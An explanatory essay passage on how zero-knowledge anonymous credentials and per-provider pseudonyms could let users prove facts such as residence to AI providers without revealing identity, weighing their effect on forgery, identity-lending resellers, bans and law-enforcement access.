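Since the 1980s, cryptographers have been developing credentials that let a person prove one fact, such as being over 18, without revealing who they are. A modern version would work roughly like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks the person's documents once and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone.
2. When an AI provider asks about a fact, the phone calculates a proof that it holds a validly signed credential and that the credential contains that fact. The proof leaves out the name, the document number and the signature itself.
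3. The provider checks the proof with the issuer's public key. It doesn't have to contact the issuer, who therefore never learns which services the person uses.
4. The phone also calculates a pseudonym for that provider, and proves that it used the secret number tied to the credential:

pseudonym = H(secret number, provider's name)

H is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from the pseudonym to the secret number. A person always gets the same pseudonym at Anthropic, so they cannot use the credential to open a second account after a ban. They get a different pseudonym at OpenAI, and the companies cannot match the two pseudonyms.

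Some digital ID systems let people reveal only selected details but attach the same signature every time, so separate uses of the ID can still be linked. A group of cryptographers criticised the EU's design for a digital identity wallet on these grounds in 2024. Every member state is supposed to offer its citizens such a wallet by the end of 2026.

The benefit to honest users depends on which fact the provider asks them to prove. The Russian in New Zealand could have proved residence there, which is what Anthropic's rule is about, without showing Anthropic a passport, provided New Zealand issued such credentials to people on temporary visas. If Anthropic asked for proof of citizenship instead, the system would keep the user's name private, but the user might still lose the account. Under an order like the one in June, a credential could show that a subscriber was a US citizen or permanent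 resident, but not who was sending requests through another company's product.

Digital IDs would make forgery much harder, because the provider would check a digital signature instead of a photograph of a document, and document checks are the weakest part of current identity software. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI accepts digital IDs for its checks.

People could still lend their identities to resellers. A villager whom a reseller pays to take a selfie could just as easily approve a proof on a phone. The pseudonym would limit each lender to one account per provider, as OpenAI's current rule does. A provider could also demand a new proof every month. If the reseller paid $30 for each proof, an account would cost $360 a year instead of $30, and the reseller would have to stay in touch with the lender. A credential also would not stop resellers from passing on other people's requests or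 show the provider what a customer intends to do.

Anonymity also means that the provider has no name to give the police if a customer uses the model to plan an attack. Some designs include a sealed copy of the person's identity, which an independent body can open on a court's order, but dissidents would then have to trust that body. Many would also have to get their credential from the government they oppose, which could refuse. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues favour several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust. But someone could then get a credential from each issuer and use each credential to open a separate account.
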